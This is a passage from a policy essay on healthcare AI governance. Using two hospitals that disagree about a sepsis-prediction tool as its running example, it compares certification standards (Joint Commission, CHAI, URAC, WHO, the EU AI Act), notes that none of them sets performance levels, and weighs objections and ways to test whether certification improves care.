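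Ho and Caals (2024), in *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, describe the Act's requirements as *proxies of trustworthiness*. Users, providers and regulators divide the work of checking a system, so a hospital can rely partly on others' checks. This fits A's presumption fairly well. But Ho and Caals think the standard proxies are inadequate for systems that companies are still testing in the real world or in a *regulatory sandbox*, a supervised setting for trying new technology. B could argue that a tool's first months at a new hospital resemble such a test, especially if the hospital has tuned it to its own records.

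The World Health Organization (WHO) writes mainly for governments and companies. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviews 19 governance frameworks, including WHO documents from 2021 and 2024. The 2021 document calls for evaluating a tool's performance before deployment and monitoring it afterwards. Under the 2024 document, developers should tell those who deploy a system about its risks, and governments could require general-purpose models to achieve certain outcomes. Such requirements could lead to performance levels, which each government would have to set.

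Alami and colleagues gave the 2024 document the highest overall quality score of the 19 (77%), but only 2 out of 7 for how readily an organization could put it into practice. Neither WHO document covers how a tool fits into clinical workflows, which is much of what a hospital has to work out. A health ministry could learn a lot from them, but they would do little to settle the dispute between A and B.

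### Procedures without performance levels

The table compares the published outlines of these standards. The Joint Commission entries follow the 2025 guidance. Validation covers testing and monitoring a tool, oversight covers how clinicians check and override its output, and use covers the permitted tasks, staff training and what patients are told.

| Standard | Validation | Oversight | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
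| Joint Commission | Procedure | Nothing specific | Procedure |
| CHAI playbooks | Procedure, including a silent evaluation | Procedure | Procedure |
| URAC | Procedure, including local testing | Procedure | Procedure |
| ANSI/HSI 2800 | Procedure, mainly monitoring | Procedure | Procedure |
| FDA device rules | Procedure for the manufacturer | Nothing for the hospital | Nothing for the hospital |
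| EU AI Act | Procedure, mostly for the provider | Procedure | Procedure |
| WHO guidance | Procedure | Nothing specific | Procedure, mainly training |

None of the entries is a performance level. This pattern seems common in the wider literature. Of the 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed, 18 included validation or evaluation, but only three of the eight written for individual organizations outlined metrics for judging a tool after launch.

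Hospitals differ in their patients and values, which is a good reason not to set one sensitivity limit for all of them, but a standard could require each hospital to choose and publish its own. Hospitals A and B would still make different decisions at 52%, but each could see why the other decided as it did. The existing standards come close to this in places. For example, CHAI advises hospitals to establish clear criteria for retiring a tool, and a sensitivity limit could be one of them.

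### Objections to common standards

Small hospitals may lack the resources for this work. Hackensack Meridian's certification took three weeks, but the framework behind it had been in use for four years, according to the consultant in Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation's 1st Healthcare AI Certification*. The consulting firm had worked with the health system since 2021 and assembled evidence for each standard before the survey. A rural hospital with no data analyst would start with far less in place. CHAI's own presentation lists difficulties community health centers face, including limited IT, small compliance teams, staff turnover and little power to negotiate with vendors.

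Joint Commission leaders told Olsen (2026), in *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, that they designed the certification to work for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Hospitals can use their existing safety committees, and CHAI provides free templates and suggests sharing services with other organizations. This makes the paperwork easier, but a hospital still needs 369 sepsis cases to estimate sensitivity precisely. The 2025 guidance also lets hospitals use vendor-supplied monitoring, which may leave the vendor measuring its own product.

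Another way to reduce the burden is to expect less of hospitals with fewer resources. Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026) found in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* that existing frameworks tended to assume a large academic health system with many kinds of expertise. They propose a five-level scale, from ad hoc governance to leading practice, so that each organization can choose a realistic target. Lower targets make sense for committees and dashboards but are harder to justify for testing, because a missed case of sepsis is just as dangerous in a small hospital.

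Companies that sell AI also help write the standards. CHAI has more than 3,000 members, including start-ups and established firms, and its playbooks shaped the certification. Vendors have an interest in standards that require documents instead of a minimum level of performance, as do hospitals that don't want to switch off a tool they have paid for. Their influence may explain why the standards set no such minimum, but the differences between hospitals would also explain it.

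CHAI replies, in effect, that anyone can join and that it seeks consensus across the field. Vendors also know things about their tools that nobody else does. But open membership does not give everyone equal influence, because a large company can send staff to every working group while a patient group may struggle to send anyone. Publishing drafts, objections and members' financial interests would let outsiders judge whether companies had weakened a requirement.

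Certification could also become an exercise in collecting documents. A hospital can have a monitoring policy, a dashboard and a training record for every nurse, and still never look up the patients its sepsis tool missed. Ho and Caals make a similar point about healthcare facilities in general. Someone may think a facility's procedures are comprehensive and up to date, and still not trust the facility because they doubt staff will follow them.

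Legal incentives may make this worse. *AI Governance in Health Care*, an article by the US law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that certification could provide evidence of responsible practice in litigation, and that organizations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. A hospital could then seek the certificate mainly for legal protection. A small hospital that tested its tools carefully but could not afford the certificate might look worse in court than a certified hospital that tested its tools badly.

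Even if accreditation can become box-ticking, an outside check is still better than a hospital's own assurance. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why URAC Sees Urgency in Creating an AI Accreditation in Healthcare*, Griffin contrasts endorsing principles with having someone come in and check that an organization follows them. Klein says that the Joint Commission's survey was as rigorous as its usual inspections of operating rooms and emergency departments. Surveyors could make box-ticking harder by choosing one high-risk tool and asking questions that a hospital with only written policies would have trouble answering: what the tool's latest local sensitivity is, what result would make the hospital withdraw it, and who could pause it that night.

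The last objection is that standards stay the same while tools change. A vendor may update a language model several times a year, whereas the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and its duties for medical devices start at least three years later. Standards that set procedures go out of date more slowly, because "test each new version" remains good advice whatever the version does. This is an advantage of leaving out performance levels, but the same flexibility lets A and B reach opposite decisions. A standard could keep its procedures fixed and put any numerical limits in an annex that experts review every year.

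### Whether certification improves care

None of these organizations cites evidence that certified hospitals have better patient outcomes. The programs are also very new, and by early December 2026 Hackensack Meridian had held its certificate for about four months. The research behind such standards is limited. Only six of the 19 frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed came from primary studies, and 14 scored 3 or lower out of 7 for the methods used to develop them.

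There is some evidence that preparing for certification changes procedures. According to Biz New Orleans, the first certified health system added rules on what to tell patients, how to monitor tools and how to report safety problems. It also created separate reviews for generative AI and for *agentic* AI, which can take actions by itself. The account comes from the consulting firm that did the work and planned to sell AI governance software. Even if accurate, the account does not show whether staff caught more errors afterwards.

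Comparing certified hospitals with others would not answer that question, because the hospitals that apply first are probably the ones that already govern AI well. Suppose their sepsis tools caught 65% of cases both before and after certification, while tools elsewhere caught 55%. Anyone who compared only the two groups would wrongly attribute the 10-point difference to certification.

The Joint Commission could run a fairer test by randomly deciding which applicants to survey first and measuring all of them before any of them began preparing. Since a study of deaths would need thousands of patients, researchers could start by counting how many planted errors staff correct or timing how long each hospital takes to pause a tool after a simulated fault. If certified hospitals did no better than those still waiting, the Joint Commission would have good reason to change what its surveyors check.
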